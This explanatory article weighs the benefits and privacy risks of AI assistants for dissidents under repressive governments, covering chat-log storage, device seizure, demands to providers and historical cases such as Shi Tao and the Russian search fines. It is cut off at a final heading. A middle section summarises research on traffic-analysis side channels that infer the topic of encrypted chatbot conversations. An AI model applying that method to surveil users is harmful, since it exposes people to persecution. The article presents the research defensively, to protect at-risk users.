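# AI assistants for dissidents under repressive governments: benefits, exposure and safer use

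## What an AI assistant receives, and who might try to read it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers requests written in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a statistical model that composes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next word. Dissidents, meaning people who peacefully oppose or expose a government and may be punished for it, use assistants as other people do, to draft, translate and summarise text. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF), a US nonprofit, runs a programme for such users. HRF's *AI for Individual Rights* lists research, translation and campaign drafts among the jobs a small group can now do without a large staff.

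An AI assistant usually runs on the servers of a company, called the provider. The user sends a prompt, which can be text or a file, and gets an answer back. The stored record of prompts and answers is the chat log. A dissident's log may identify the user and their sources, and reveal what the user plans to do next.

### The path of one prompt

Suppose police took an activist's colleague from her flat two nights ago. The activist has drafted a statement that gives the time of the arrest and quotes a neighbour who saw it. He pastes the draft into an assistant and asks for a shorter English version without the neighbour's name. Omitting the name protects the neighbour when the statement is published, but anyone who reads the prompt will see the name and can tell that it is sensitive.

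On the device, the draft is plain text that can be read by anyone holding the unlocked phone or laptop and by any spyware on it. Closing the chat may not erase it. Kankanamge, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application*, staged crimes with ChatGPT's Windows program and searched the computer with common forensic tools. The computer's memory still held chat text after they deleted the program, as long as nobody had restarted the machine. Traces in the Windows registry also survived a shutdown. They did not test a computer with an encrypted disk, which would have been harder to search.

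Encryption scrambles the text sent between the device and the provider so that only someone with the right key can read it. The owner of the café Wi-Fi, the internet company and a state agency tapping the line therefore see only metadata, which is data about a communication other than its content, such as its time, size, sender and destination. When Kankanamge and colleagues recorded their own traffic, they could read the lookup of a chatgpt.com address. An observer can thus learn that someone on a particular connection used ChatGPT at 23:10, and can compare that with a statement that appeared at midnight.

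That layer of encryption ends at the provider's servers, which process the draft as readable text and receive metadata with it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists device identifiers, the operating system, the internet address and the user's general location among the data the company collects. The provider therefore holds both the draft and data that can identify the user, whereas the internet company holds only the identifying data.

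The model then reads the draft and writes an answer, and both go into the chat log. OpenAI keeps such content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. Answering does not change the model, but the provider may later train on the chat if the user's settings allow it. Some assistants also save facts about the user as "memories" that carry over from one chat to the next.

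Automated safety checks scan the text for signs of misuse, and a flag can override a privacy setting. Anthropic explains on its help page *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* that it may still use flagged chats to enforce its policies and for safety research. A statement that describes beatings or quotes threats could plausibly be flagged.

A few people may then read the chat. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters, or improve the model (unless the user has opted out). Google also uses human reviewers, who may read even temporary chats for safety purposes. Anthropic removes the user's ID from chats before anyone reviews them for training, and Google unlinks chats from the account before passing them to contractors. These steps protect the activist more than the neighbour,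 whose name is still in the text.

Companies can keep a chat after the user deletes it. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal reasons, while Google keeps chats for up to three years if reviewers have read them.

An AI agent acts for the user, with access to files, accounts or programs. If the activist tells an agent to finish the statement in a case folder, it may also open the other files there and send their contents to the model. HRF warns that "agents are not privacy tools." An open-weight model, by contrast, is one that anyone can download and run on their own device, without sending chats over a network to a provider's servers and reviewers. The device is then the remaining point of exposure. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) reports that LM Studio, a popular program for running such models, saves every chat in a readable, timestamped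 file until the user deletes it, and that an examiner can often recover the file even then.

### Why a messenger's encryption does not carry over

Many activists already use Signal or WhatsApp, and may assume that an encrypted chat with an assistant works the same way. Those messengers use end-to-end encryption. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) explains that the sender's device scrambles the message, the company passes it along, and the recipient's device unscrambles it with a key that the company never has. A thief who breaks into the company, a curious employee or a government with a court order therefore can't get readable messages from the company.

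With an assistant, the provider is the recipient, because its computers have to read the draft in order to shorten it. Knodel and colleagues point out that a model given the encrypted version could extract nothing meaningful from it, which follows from the mathematical definition of secure encryption. For a cloud assistant to help with a private message, some device must therefore send it a readable copy. However good the messenger is, its protections against thieves, employees and court orders do not cover that copy.

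Meta's AI assistant is built into WhatsApp, an end-to-end encrypted messaging app. *Artificial Insecurity*, by the digital rights group Access Now, explains that when one person in a conversation asks the assistant a question about their messages, that part of the conversation loses its end-to-end encryption. This can happen without the other person's agreement. WhatsApp offers a setting that blocks this, but users must switch it on separately for each chat.

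ChatGPT and Gemini do not offer end-to-end encryption as standard. Some smaller services encrypt prompts all the way to a sealed part of a server's processor, which is designed to stop the operator from seeing inside.

### What the log adds to a search history or a mailbox

Police and courts have long known how useful a search history can be. Over months, it can show a person's health worries, religion and family troubles, as Knodel and colleagues note. But it consists of fragments, and an investigator has to guess the reasons for the searches. Someone who searched for a prison's address may be a relative, a lawyer or a delivery driver.

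An email account holds whole sentences, and it exposes more than a chat log in one respect, because it also contains other people's letters and shows who knows whom. But most of it is text the writer decided to send, while the activist's chat log would include the versions he decided against. In one prompt he might write "take out the part about the bribe, we can't prove it", and in the next he might ask how the ministry is likely to react if the statement appears before Friday's hearing. A prosecutor who reads these has the accusation, the doubt about it, the plan and the neighbour's name together, in order and in the activist's own words. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, call conversation histories a rich repository of private information and attribute this to users telling chatbots personal things to get better advice.

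### Five routes to the record

**Seizing the device** is the best documented route. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined four phones that Jordanian authorities had taken from activists and later returned, and read court records from three more cases. Its report *From Protest to Peril* (2026) concludes with high confidence that the authorities copied data from all seven people's devices with tools made by Cellebrite, an Israeli company. Such tools can extract chats, saved passwords, web history, app data and sometimes deleted material. When one student organiser refused to give a passcode, officers unlocked the phone by holding it up to the student's face, and it was later returned with the passcode on a piece of tape.

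A phone is harder to read if nobody has unlocked it since it last restarted, because much of its data is still encrypted. This does not guarantee protection. The student's phone had restarted the day before the extraction, and Citizen Lab could not determine how the authorities got in.

Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite* reports that an official document confirms Russian authorities used the same company's tools on the phone of Andrey Pivovarov, an opposition activist. They apparently failed to get into his MacBook. The Hacker News (2026) reported that investigators searched the phone's data for political contacts, opposition figures and the names of activist organisations. A similar search would find the neighbour's name.

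These cases concern phones in general, not assistants. But an assistant's app on an unlocked phone is usually logged in, so whoever holds the phone can read the chat log stored on the provider's servers without asking the provider for it.

**Watching the network.** Encryption hides the words but largely preserves their length. Most assistants send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, so someone watching the network can see a pattern in the sizes and timing of the pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers on such patterns to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 unrelated ones, across 28 models. For 17 of the models, they projected that an observer could catch 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic.

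That projection deserves some suspicion, and McDonald and Bar Or advise reading it conservatively. A classifier that wrongly flags one ordinary chat in 5,000 could pass a test of this size without an error. If there were 10,000 ordinary chats for each target chat, it would raise two false alarms for every target chat. Those false alarms might matter to a court but not to a security service that only wants a list of people to look at more closely.

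OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI added defences after McDonald and Bar Or warned them; other providers declined or did not reply. On one Microsoft-hosted model, random padding lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, though McDonald and Bar Or judged that the remaining risk was probably no longer a practical one with current techniques.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sorted encrypted chats into six kinds of request, such as summarising or writing code, with 76.7 per cent accuracy, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. They used open-weight models on their own server and only 60 different prompts. Their method identifies the kind of request but not its subject, such as whose arrest a summary was about. The experiments in *NetEcho* (2025) partially reconstructed the answers,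 but prompts were harder to recover. This is all laboratory work, and none of it documents a government using such methods on a dissident.

**Demanding data from the provider.** If a provider keeps chat logs, someone can request them. Google lists legal process and enforceable government requests among its grounds for processing Gemini data, and HRF warns that authoritarian governments may also send such requests. The demand may have nothing to do with the user. Access Now reports that The New York Times sought more than 20 million ChatGPT conversations in its copyright suit against OpenAI.

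**Breaching or infiltrating the provider.** In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that a database containing chat histories from users of the Chinese provider DeepSeek was open to anyone on the internet. Access Now describes another case, in which an attacker accessed OpenAI users' names, email addresses and locations through an analytics supplier. This was account data rather than conversations, but it may be the more dangerous of the two for a dissident who writes under a pseudonym. A government could also recruit someone who already has access. OpenAI limits access to staff who need it and logs every use, which makes an insider easier to catch afterwards.

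Others can also obtain a chat from the activist's colleagues or from an intermediary, meaning a company or program that stands between the user and the provider. The activist may forward the chat to a friend whose phone the police then take. He may also create a share link. Du and colleagues describe how search engines turned up such links; deleting the chat did not remove them. OpenAI has since given users control over whether search engines show their shared chats. Some intermediaries claim to protect the user. The security firm Koi found that one VPN company's browser extensions, many of which promised "AI protection", were collecting the prompts and answers of eight million people, which the company passed on to data brokers.

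### A threat model for the draft

Nobody can close all these routes at once, and someone who tries will probably give up. A threat model helps a user choose which ones to close by setting out what must be protected, from whom, by what route it could be lost and with what result. *Security Planning (Threat Modeling)* (2025), from the US digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, lists six questions for making one: what to protect, from whom, how likely the loss is, how bad it would be, how much trouble the user will take to prevent it, and who the user's allies are.

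The material around the statement needs protection, but the statement doesn't once it is public, because people are meant to read it.

| To protect | From whom | Likeliest route | If it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour's name | Police looking for witnesses | A seized phone, the activist's or a colleague's | Interrogation, or pressure to withdraw the account |
| Who wrote the statement, if it is unsigned | The security service | A seized phone; a demand to the provider | Arrest and prosecution |
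| What the colleague's lawyer plans | Prosecutors | A seized phone; a forwarded chat | A weaker defence in court |
| The hour of publication | Police, the internet company | A talkative colleague | A blocked website, or a raid beforehand |

EFF distinguishes what an adversary can do from what it will probably do. A state that controls the internet companies may be able to analyse traffic patterns, but there is much better evidence of police taking phones, so the phone comes first in this model. Where a demand to the provider ranks depends on the country and the company.

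Replacing the neighbour's name with "a witness" before pasting takes a few seconds and keeps the name out of the log, so an adversary can't get it from there by any of the five routes. The original draft is still on the laptop, though. Moving the whole job to a local model takes an evening and means the provider never receives the text, but it doesn't protect the text if the laptop is seized.

The allies include the neighbour, who has more to lose than anyone else in the table except perhaps the colleague in custody. The activist should ask the neighbour before using the account at all. EFF's *Your Security Plan* warns that a written list of adversaries may need to be destroyed afterwards. The same applies to this table, and having an assistant draw it up would be a poor idea.

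## What drafting help is worth to an activist

The activist could keep the arrest statement out of any chat log by writing the English version himself. How much he would lose depends on who else could help. If a colleague who writes good English is still awake, an assistant saves perhaps half an hour. If nobody in the group can help, he may wait a day for a volunteer abroad to reply. An assistant's value for any task therefore depends on the next best way of doing it, which may be slower, cost money or mean showing the material to an outsider.

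### Statements and appeals

An activist's short public statement resembles the writing tasks that researchers have tested. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases and delicate emails, and offered a random half of them ChatGPT. That half took 40 per cent less time on average, and graders scored their texts 18 per cent higher. Weaker writers gained the most in quality.

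Models have improved a great deal since that experiment, so the gains could well be larger now. But the participants had no secrets in their drafts, and nobody risked prison over a mistake. If the activist needs an hour to write his statement, a 40 per cent saving gives him 24 minutes. If he then spends five minutes looking for details that could identify someone, and fifteen checking the draft against his notes because assistants make errors, he has saved four minutes. He would save much more if English were his third language and the statement would otherwise take him an afternoon.

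Some of the time he saves may also have been useful to the group. Three South Korean organisations published a *Generative AI Guide for Civil Society* in December 2025. It deliberately stops short of encouraging adoption, according to CADE's *New guide outlines how civil society organisations can approach generative AI responsibly*. An extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre warns that drafting statements with AI can cut out the work through which activists learn skills and organisations deliberate. When a group of five argues over whether to mention a bribe, its members also settle what they can prove and what risk they will accept. If one of them circulates a finished text from an assistant, they may never have that argument, and a timing experiment would count its absence as time saved.

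### Translation

Without an assistant, an activist usually relies on a paid translator or a volunteer, who learns everything in the document. In a small exile community, that person may know a witness's family or may be informing for the embassy. With an assistant, a company receives the document instead, which is better in some countries and worse in others.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) measured how much models of different sizes helped 300 professional translators across 1,800 tasks. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, the translators finished 12.3 per cent faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a translator from the middle of the group to the 57th percentile. Less skilled translators gained about four times as much speed as more skilled ones. This looks encouraging for amateurs who,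 like everyone in the study, can read both languages and correct the model. An activist who can't read the English version gains more from having it at all, but can't tell if the model has changed "detained" to "convicted".

Access Now's helpline for activists and journalists shows the drawbacks of refusing machine translation. Its director, Mohammed Al-Maskati, told Kriesel in May 2026, in *Access Now’s Mohammed Al-Maskati on protecting activists, journalists, researchers, and civil society*, that the staff speak more than ten languages between them and never put an incoming message through an AI translator. If they can't read a request, they ask whether the sender knows another language, or refer the case to a local or regional group that speaks it. Either way the sender waits, and a referral also means that another organisation learns about the problem.

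Those referrals are getting harder. Al-Maskati counted at least six help desks that disappeared after the United States cut its funding, and his own team of 25 people covers the whole world. Machine translation is therefore worth most to people who have lost their human helpers, but many of them are writing about cases that the helpline considers too sensitive for machine translation. Models that translate on the user's own computer may ease this conflict. *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #6* (Human Rights Foundation, 2026) points to TranslateGemma, a free set of models from Google that covers 55 languages and works offline.

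### Grant applications and donor reports

A funder abroad typically wants a budget, a work plan and later a report, often in a language that nobody in the group writes well. The group can hire a consultant, who will see its accounts and perhaps its payroll, or go without the money. Al-Maskati describes organisations that laid off their IT and security staff first after funding cuts, and funders that reduced existing grants to rescue other groups. More organisations are presumably competing for less money with fewer people to write the applications.

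*HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #4* (Hsu, 2025) describes a training video HRF made on this task. The presenters are Justin Moon, technical lead of HRF's AI programme, and Anna Chekhovich, financial manager of the Anti-Corruption Foundation, which the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny founded. They show how to speed up an application with AI and demonstrate tools that are more private than ChatGPT. Chekhovich is a credible teacher because few nonprofits have more reason to protect their financial records than hers, which Russia has banned as extremist and whose donors it prosecutes.

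Hsu gives no figures for hours saved or grants won. HRF could collect them fairly easily by asking the groups it trains how long an application took before and after the training. Hours saved would be the better measure, because a more polished application may win money that another dissident group would have received.

The Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (July 2026) describes how AI could speed up donor reporting at a hypothetical pro-democracy organisation in Turkey with twenty employees. An AI system would take in transcripts of staff meetings, weekly updates and internal messages, and draft the annual report in minutes instead of days, "if not weeks or months". The organisation would have to collect in one place information that the police would otherwise have to piece together from twenty people's phones.

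The same article contains the Human Rights Foundation's (HRF) broadest claim of benefit, which is that dissidents could plan, research and build complex products in minutes or hours instead of weeks or months, and for ten or a hundred dollars instead of ten thousand or a hundred thousand, a thousandfold saving in cost. By comparison, the 40 per cent cut in time that Noy and Zhang found amounts to working about 1.7 times as fast. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Noy and Zhang studied short texts written with a 2023 chatbot and HRF is describing whole projects handed to 2026 agents. But HRF reports no timed task and says this idea kept the programme going while its first agents were "buggy", so the claim is better read as a statement of ambition. It is plausible for a first version of a website, but a grant application still has to wait for the partner's signature and last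 year's receipts.

HRF also promotes and funds such tools, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence. Demand does seem real. *How Autocrats Weaponize AI* (Cevallos, 2025) reports that 97.1 per cent of activists and partners surveyed by CANVAS, an organisation that trains nonviolent movements, wanted to learn more about using AI in their work. But Cevallos helps lead the CANVAS programme that teaches this, and people who answer a trainer's survey are probably already interested in training. An essay for the Social Science Research Council leaves open whether such tools change what movements achieve.

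### Laws and testimony

A bill before parliament is public, so asking an AI assistant to summarise it reveals little beyond an interest in the subject. Without a summary, a reader needs a lawyer or a free evening, and most people the bill would affect have neither. During Kenya's protests against the 2024 finance bill, activists offered chatbots, including one called Finance Bill GPT, that answered questions about the proposed taxes. The president withdrew the bill in June, after protesters stormed parliament and police shot some of them dead. Nobody can reliably say how much the chatbots contributed to the withdrawal, but they made a long, technical document accessible to people who had a day or two to form an opinion.

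The decision to use an assistant is harder with witness testimony. A volunteer might need weeks to read a hundred interviews and note which ones mention the same officer. An assistant could do much of this in an afternoon, which may save more time than using one for any other task here, but the group would have to share the witnesses' names. Hiring an outside analyst also means sharing those names, but only with one person, whom the group can question first.

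Chekhovich has worked on a similar problem. Investigators at the Anti-Corruption Foundation search thousands of documents for hidden wealth, and she and a team of developers built the Corruption Disrespector to help them. According to Human Rights Foundation's *Announcing the AI Hack for Freedom Hackathon Winners* (2026), users upload company registers, financial records and court filings in several languages. The program picks out people, companies, addresses and accounts, compares them with the organisation's earlier research, and maps the connections. The announcement does not report a trial against human investigators, so it's unclear how many real links the program finds or how many false ones it produces. The privacy risk depends on the data. Many company registers are public, but if the Kremlin obtained the earlier research, it would learn whom the investigators are looking at.

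Al-Maskati makes the same distinction. He is content for staff to have an AI summarise an article that is already online, but he calls doing the same with a private request for help "a red line I don't want to cross".

### Websites and small programs

AI assistants save a small group the most money on software, because the alternative is paying a developer, who may also end up holding the site's passwords and its list of supporters. Farida Nabourema, a Togolese human rights defender, did without one. By Hsu's account, she described the site she wanted to Lovable, a service that turns plain-language instructions into working software, and published a Free Togo website in under an hour. This is the most convincing of the Human Rights Foundation's (HRF) examples, because a named activist did the work herself on a real campaign. In July 2025 HRF also reported that a rights group's website had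 taken only eight minutes to make by voice command, but that example is less informative because Moon and Jack Dorsey, a founder of Twitter, gave the commands.

AI saves less work when a mistake in the code could hurt someone. Unlike a broken campaign page, which is only embarrassing, a faulty messaging app can expose everyone who uses it. HRF itself tells activists not to rely on AI to design or audit security, and to have experienced developers review any code meant for high-risk settings. A group that follows this advice still needs a trusted developer, though for fewer hours.

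Bitchat is the AI-assisted program with the widest reported use. Dorsey built it with an AI coding tool, and it passes encrypted messages between nearby phones over Bluetooth when the internet is down. The Human Rights Foundation reports that hundreds of thousands of Ugandans installed it before the January 2026 election, after the opposition candidate Bobi Wine urged them to. It also reports that use in Iran more than tripled during a shutdown. AI-assisted software can evidently reach many people in a crisis. But Dorsey had decades of experience and a famous name, and installation counts don't show how many messages were delivered.

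### What became of the hackathon tools

In January 2026 in Austin, HRF began its main test of what dissidents themselves can build by pairing eight of them with software developers for 28 hours. Each team produced a tool, and the three prizewinners were the Corruption Disrespector, Stringer Safety and Pathos. Stringer Safety lets a journalist share a location with trusted contacts and send them an alarm with one tap. Pathos, built by a team led by the Venezuelan opposition politician Leopoldo López, let users report events, receive small payments in bitcoin and ask a private AI assistant for help with strategy.

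Pathos, which its developers call Agora, has the fullest record of what happened next. Ross, one of the developers, wrote in *Building Agora* that Venezuelan activists were organising with it within hours. The same month, the Human Rights Foundation declared it "already proven effective" because people had earned bitcoin by sharing images of political prisoners. The developers then looked at several months of data. López's team had brought in more than 1,000 members of his party's community, but people came when there was money on offer and then disappeared (Fain, *Agora Launched at Oslo Freedom Forum*). The app did little that existing ones did not. The team rebuilt it and relaunched it in June as a platform for raising money for activists and political prisoners (Fain, 2026, *World Liberty Congress Launches Agora at Oslo Freedom Forum*).

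Fain had every reason to flatter the product, so this unflattering account is unusually good evidence. The team wrote the first version in a weekend but needed until June to find out what activists wanted from it. AI shortened the writing, but for a group with few people, finding out what activists want may be the bigger job.

A second hackathon followed in Nashville in May. Beforehand, the activists spent three days at HRF's Agent Camp in San Diego, where a company called Finite helped them learn to run their own open-source agents. Human Rights Foundation's *Announcing the Winners of AI Hack for Freedom II* (2026) reports that team captains, who in January could only guide the developers, now wrote quite a bit of the code themselves. If activists can also do this without engineers nearby, it matters more than the prizes, because an activist who can repair her own program does not have to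 find a developer she trusts every time it breaks.

Two of the winning tools were for teaching. Tarkus prepares lessons for workshops on nonviolent struggle and alerts the trainer when participants seem lost or distressed. Roshan is a tutor for girls whom the authorities keep out of school. It can work offline, and the Afghan entrepreneur Roya Mahboob planned to offer it to her network of 2,000 students in Afghanistan, though it was still in testing when HRF announced the prize. An announcement made on the last day of a hackathon can only describe prototypes, and the experience with Agora suggests checking on them again after four months. HRF co-hosted a third hackathon in September 2026 and funded six more projects in November.

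### A face for someone in hiding

Besides saving activists time, AI can present their material so that nobody has to appear on screen. After Venezuela's disputed presidential election in July 2024, a group of Latin American media organisations created two AI-generated newscasters to present reports on the crisis. Cevallos writes that the avatars helped to protect real reporters from government retribution. This is plausible, because the police had no presenter to recognise, whereas a human stand-in would have taken on the danger. But Cevallos gives the case only one sentence and doesn't say how anyone established that reporters were safer. The people who gathered the news still had to telephone sources and send in their copy, which could expose them.

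Zuka, a tool from the Nashville hackathon, would give individual activists the same kind of cover. The Rwandan activist Anaïse Kanimba asked for it three days after a Rwandan YouTuber with more than 60,000 followers died in custody. In *Building Zuka*, the tool's developer, Ross, explains how it works. An activist invents a persona, and AI produces its face and videos. The persona publishes with its own cryptographic key, separate from the activist's, so outsiders see no link between the two. It also has its own bitcoin wallet to pay for the AI.

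Ross says the result is a voice that a regime cannot trace back to a person. That is a strong claim for 48 hours' work, and the protection covers only some of the ways a regime could find the activist. Each persona's key and wallet are stored in an encrypted backup that the activist's own account can open. This helps if the activist loses their phone, but it is dangerous if the phone is seized while unlocked. The activist also has to send the idea for an AI-written script to a model, which could expose them. Wearing a mask and filming in an empty room gives part of the same protection with less setup, although the activist's voice could still identify them.

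### What the helpline will not do

Al-Maskati objects to using AI in sensitive cases less because of the quality of its output than because it could damage people's trust in the helpline. They send it the details of a hacked account or an arrest because they believe it will keep them private. "How will beneficiaries trust us in the future", he asked Kriesel, if they learn that staff run their cases through an AI? A leak would be worse, but by his argument the helpline could lose their trust even without one. People who suspect that an AI will read their messages may leave out important details or not write at all.

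He also says that security is compromised as soon as AI is involved. That goes too far as a general rule, since a model on an offline laptop sends no data to anyone. It is easier to defend as a policy for 25 people who handle requests around the clock, because a flat ban is easy to remember on a night shift and easy to explain to the person asking for help. The helpline's internal policy does permit AI for public material. Before adopting any tool, the staff ask where it is based, who develops it, what data it collects and how long it keeps that data. If they can't get answers, they prefer a less advanced tool that protects the information.

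His other doubt is about money. He has watched human rights organisations spend heavily on technology to reduce their workload while losing the people who could run it safely, and he would rather invest in staff. He mentions security courses that cost $10,000 a person, which no nonprofit he knows of can afford. An assistant costs only a few dollars a month, but somebody in the group still has to decide which files it may see, and the group may have just laid that person off.

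## How governments have identified dissidents through online services

Anyone deciding which files an AI assistant may see can learn from how governments have traced people through older online services. Investigators usually started with a text, an account name or a suspect, then looked for a record linking that lead to a person or an offence.

### Yahoo and Shi Tao

At a staff meeting in April 2004, Shi Tao, a journalist at a business newspaper in Changsha, China, heard a summary of a Communist Party order about the coming fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. That night he sent his notes from a Yahoo email account to a website in New York, which published them under a pseudonym.

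Two days later the Beijing State Security Bureau sent Yahoo's Beijing office a written demand for the account's registration details, login times, internet addresses and recent messages. Its officers had the text and the email address but not the sender's name. It isn't clear how they got the address. Yahoo complied with the demand. According to the court's verdict, the login data led to a connection at Shi's newspaper at 11.32 on the night of the meeting. Police arrested him in November. The following April a court sentenced him to ten years in prison for sending state secrets abroad, and he served more than eight years.

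Because the notes were already on the internet, the police needed only a time and an internet address from the mailbox to link them to an office where only a few people could have written them. An activist who publishes an unsigned statement runs a similar risk if the provider of his AI assistant keeps a record of who asked it to shorten the English version, and when.

Yahoo argued that its staff in China had to obey Chinese law. Its general counsel told the US Congress in 2006 that the company had not known what the investigation was about. The next year a human rights group published the demand, which mentioned state secrets, a charge Chinese authorities often bring against journalists. Yahoo apologised and settled with Shi's family.

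### Saudi agents on Twitter's staff

Saudi officials also wanted to identify anonymous critics on Twitter, an American company that could refuse their requests. According to US prosecutors, the officials recruited two Twitter employees. One of them, Ahmad Abouammo, managed media partnerships in the Middle East. He looked up the email address and phone number behind @mujtahidd, an account with more than a million followers that accused the royal family of corruption. He received a luxury watch and at least $300,000.

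Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer whose job did not require him to look at users' personal details, opened the data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. Managers confronted him that December, and he flew to Saudi Arabia the next day. In 2022, a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, another former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent.

It is harder to establish what the data led to. In 2018 Saudi police detained Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an aid worker who ran an anonymous satirical account, and a court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. His family believes the infiltrators exposed him. That is plausible, but the police could have identified him in other ways, and the public evidence doesn't show which happened.

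According to prosecutors, Saudi police had also made official requests to Twitter about at least 33 of the accounts Alzabarah accessed. A provider's record of refusing government requests therefore can't guarantee that those governments didn't get the data another way.

### Russia's fines for searching

Shi and the person behind @mujtahidd had both published something, but Russian courts can also fine people for what they look up online. Since 1 September 2025, Article 13.53 of the Code of Administrative Offences has covered deliberately searching the internet for material the user knows to be extremist and gaining access to it, including through a VPN or another tool for getting round blocks. The fine is 3,000 to 5,000 roubles, roughly $40 to $65.

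The law defines "extremist" material broadly. According to *Expansion of anti-extremism and anti-terrorism legislation*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), the justice ministry's list of banned materials had more than 5,400 entries in July 2025, the month Navalny's memoir was added. The legal article also covers other content that falls under the anti-extremism law, according to Antipov's *Ищете запрещенную музыку через VPN?* (2026). International IDEA's *New law penalizes ‘extremist’ internet searches* (2025) reports that the legal definition includes material from independent media and human rights groups. An activist could therefore commit the offence by looking up such material to check a fact.

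The authorities have to show intent, but EUAA found it unclear how they would do so. The law also does not specify how they are to learn of a search, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Opens First Case Under Law Punishing Online Searches for 'Extremist' Content* (2025) points out. A web search leaves traces in much the same places as a prompt: on the device, with the company that answers it and, as metadata, with the mobile operator. The cases under Article 13.53 are therefore some of the best available evidence on how police might discover a prompt. No public account of these cases mentions an AI assistant, and it remains untested whether a question to one would count as a search.

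### What the FSB knew about a bus passenger

On the morning of 24 September 2025, Sergey Glukhikh, a 20-year-old medical student who worked as a nurse in the Urals city of Kamensk-Uralsky, searched Google for "Azov brigade" on his iPhone while riding the bus to work, and looked at the pictures. Azov is a Ukrainian military unit that Russia has banned as a terrorist organisation. The results included its badge, which is on Russia's register of extremist materials.

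OVD-Info (2025), a Russian group that tracks political persecution, gives his lawyer's account. While Glukhikh was still on the bus, a stranger called and suggested meeting outside the hospital to discuss alternative civilian service. Officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, put him in a car there, held him for two hours, copied everything on his phone and let him go. On 8 October they picked him up again and took him to the police, who drew up a charge.

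A judge sent the case back for corrections in November. In the amended version, the police accused him of deliberately searching for Azov's insignia, according to sakharov.fr's *Police officers have modified the official report in a case* (2025). On 10 December the court fined him 3,000 roubles. By then he had left his job because, his lawyer said, people at the hospital were hounding him.

The lawyer, Sergey Barsukov, at first claimed that the internet provider had passed the information to the FSB unprompted, according to Mediazona's *Searched and about to be fined* (2025). EUAA later repeated this as fact, but it probably isn't true in that form. The mobile operator, T2, denied handing over anyone's search history, and Meduza's *Russian officials are prosecuting their first case over an ‘illegal Internet search’* explains that an operator can't read a Google query because the connection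 is encrypted. But T2's denial covered only search history, so the police could still have asked it for metadata to confirm that Barsukov's client was using a search engine at that time. A reliable VPN would have hidden that from T2 too.

In court, however, a police officer testified that an FSB officer sitting next to Glukhikh on the bus had seen him searching, according to The Moscow Times' *First Russian Fined for Googling 'Extremist' Content* (2025). People do get reported for what is on their screens. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Big brothers* (2025) describes a video advertisement in which a Belarusian police unit that hunts government critics asks the public to get in touch if they see someone watching "extremist" channels on the metro. But the testimony was also convenient, because Meduza notes that ordinary police may bring this charge only when they detect the offence directly. An officer's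 sighting would meet that test, but a tip from an operator would not.

The case file also contains photographs of Glukhikh's phone screen showing the search history, although Barsukov dismissed similar screenshots that circulated on Telegram as fakes. In court, FSB officer Anton Zamaraev confirmed that Glukhikh had already come to the agency's attention, but refused to say how it had learned of the search, calling its working methods a state secret. If the FSB was already interested in Glukhikh, it may have planned to call him in that day regardless of what he did on the bus, and found the search when it copied his phone.

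This seems the most likely explanation because it requires neither broken encryption nor an observer sitting nearby. Its weak point is that it treats the timing as a coincidence. It also doesn't explain why the FSB was interested. The file includes a selfie with an Azov symbol over it, and if he had shown that to anyone, they could have reported him.

A VPN could have hidden Glukhikh's traffic from T2, but it would not have stopped an officer from looking over his shoulder or copying his phone. Clearing the search history would have removed the evidence that was easiest to find, though perhaps not all of it.

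### The cases of 2026

Five more cases became public in 2026, and the authorities have not explained how they learned of the searches in any of them. On 5 February a court in Chechnya fined Isa Magamadov, aged 29, without disclosing what he had searched for, according to Caucasian Knot's *A Chechen resident was fined for searching for extremist materials*. The same month a juvenile commission in the Kemerovo region imposed a 3,000-rouble fine over a 16-year-old's search for information about a banned organisation. Nasha Niva's *In Russia, they started fining not for subscriptions, but for searching* (2026) reports that the teenager had to pay, but АПН's *Жителя Подмосковья оштрафовали за поиск экстремистских материалов в интернете* (2026) reports that the parents did.

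In August, police in Kurgan charged a 19-year-old who had used a program for reaching blocked sites to find and listen to a banned song. Antipov reports that counter-extremism officers identified him through "operational-search measures", a Russian legal term that covers anything from questioning an acquaintance to tapping a phone. If the program worked properly, his internet provider saw only an encrypted connection and could not have told the police what he was listening to. The police may have looked at his phone or heard about the song from someone he knew.

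The first known case in the Moscow region over a search for extremist material was brought in the autumn against an 18-year-old. Век could not establish what he had allegedly searched for (*В Подмосковье впервые составили протокол за поиск экстремистских материалов*, 2026). In December a Chechen court's press service announced a 3,000-rouble fine for a man born in 2002 who had used his phone's browser to look for the Telegram channel of a banned movement. The press service said he knew about the ban and visited the channel out of curiosity. The state news agency РИА Новости reported that counter-extremism police had detected the offence, but not how they did so (*Жителя Чечни оштрафовали за поиск экстремистского Telegram-канала*, 2026).

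That makes six known cases in fifteen months, though a great many people in the country must have looked up something on the list. If operators or search engines were reporting such searches automatically and the police were acting on the reports, there would presumably be thousands of fines. It seems more likely that officers are checking the phones of people they have already picked out. This inference is shaky, because courts don't publicise every case and the FSB could collect searches for purposes other than a $40 fine.

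### A forgotten message to a bot

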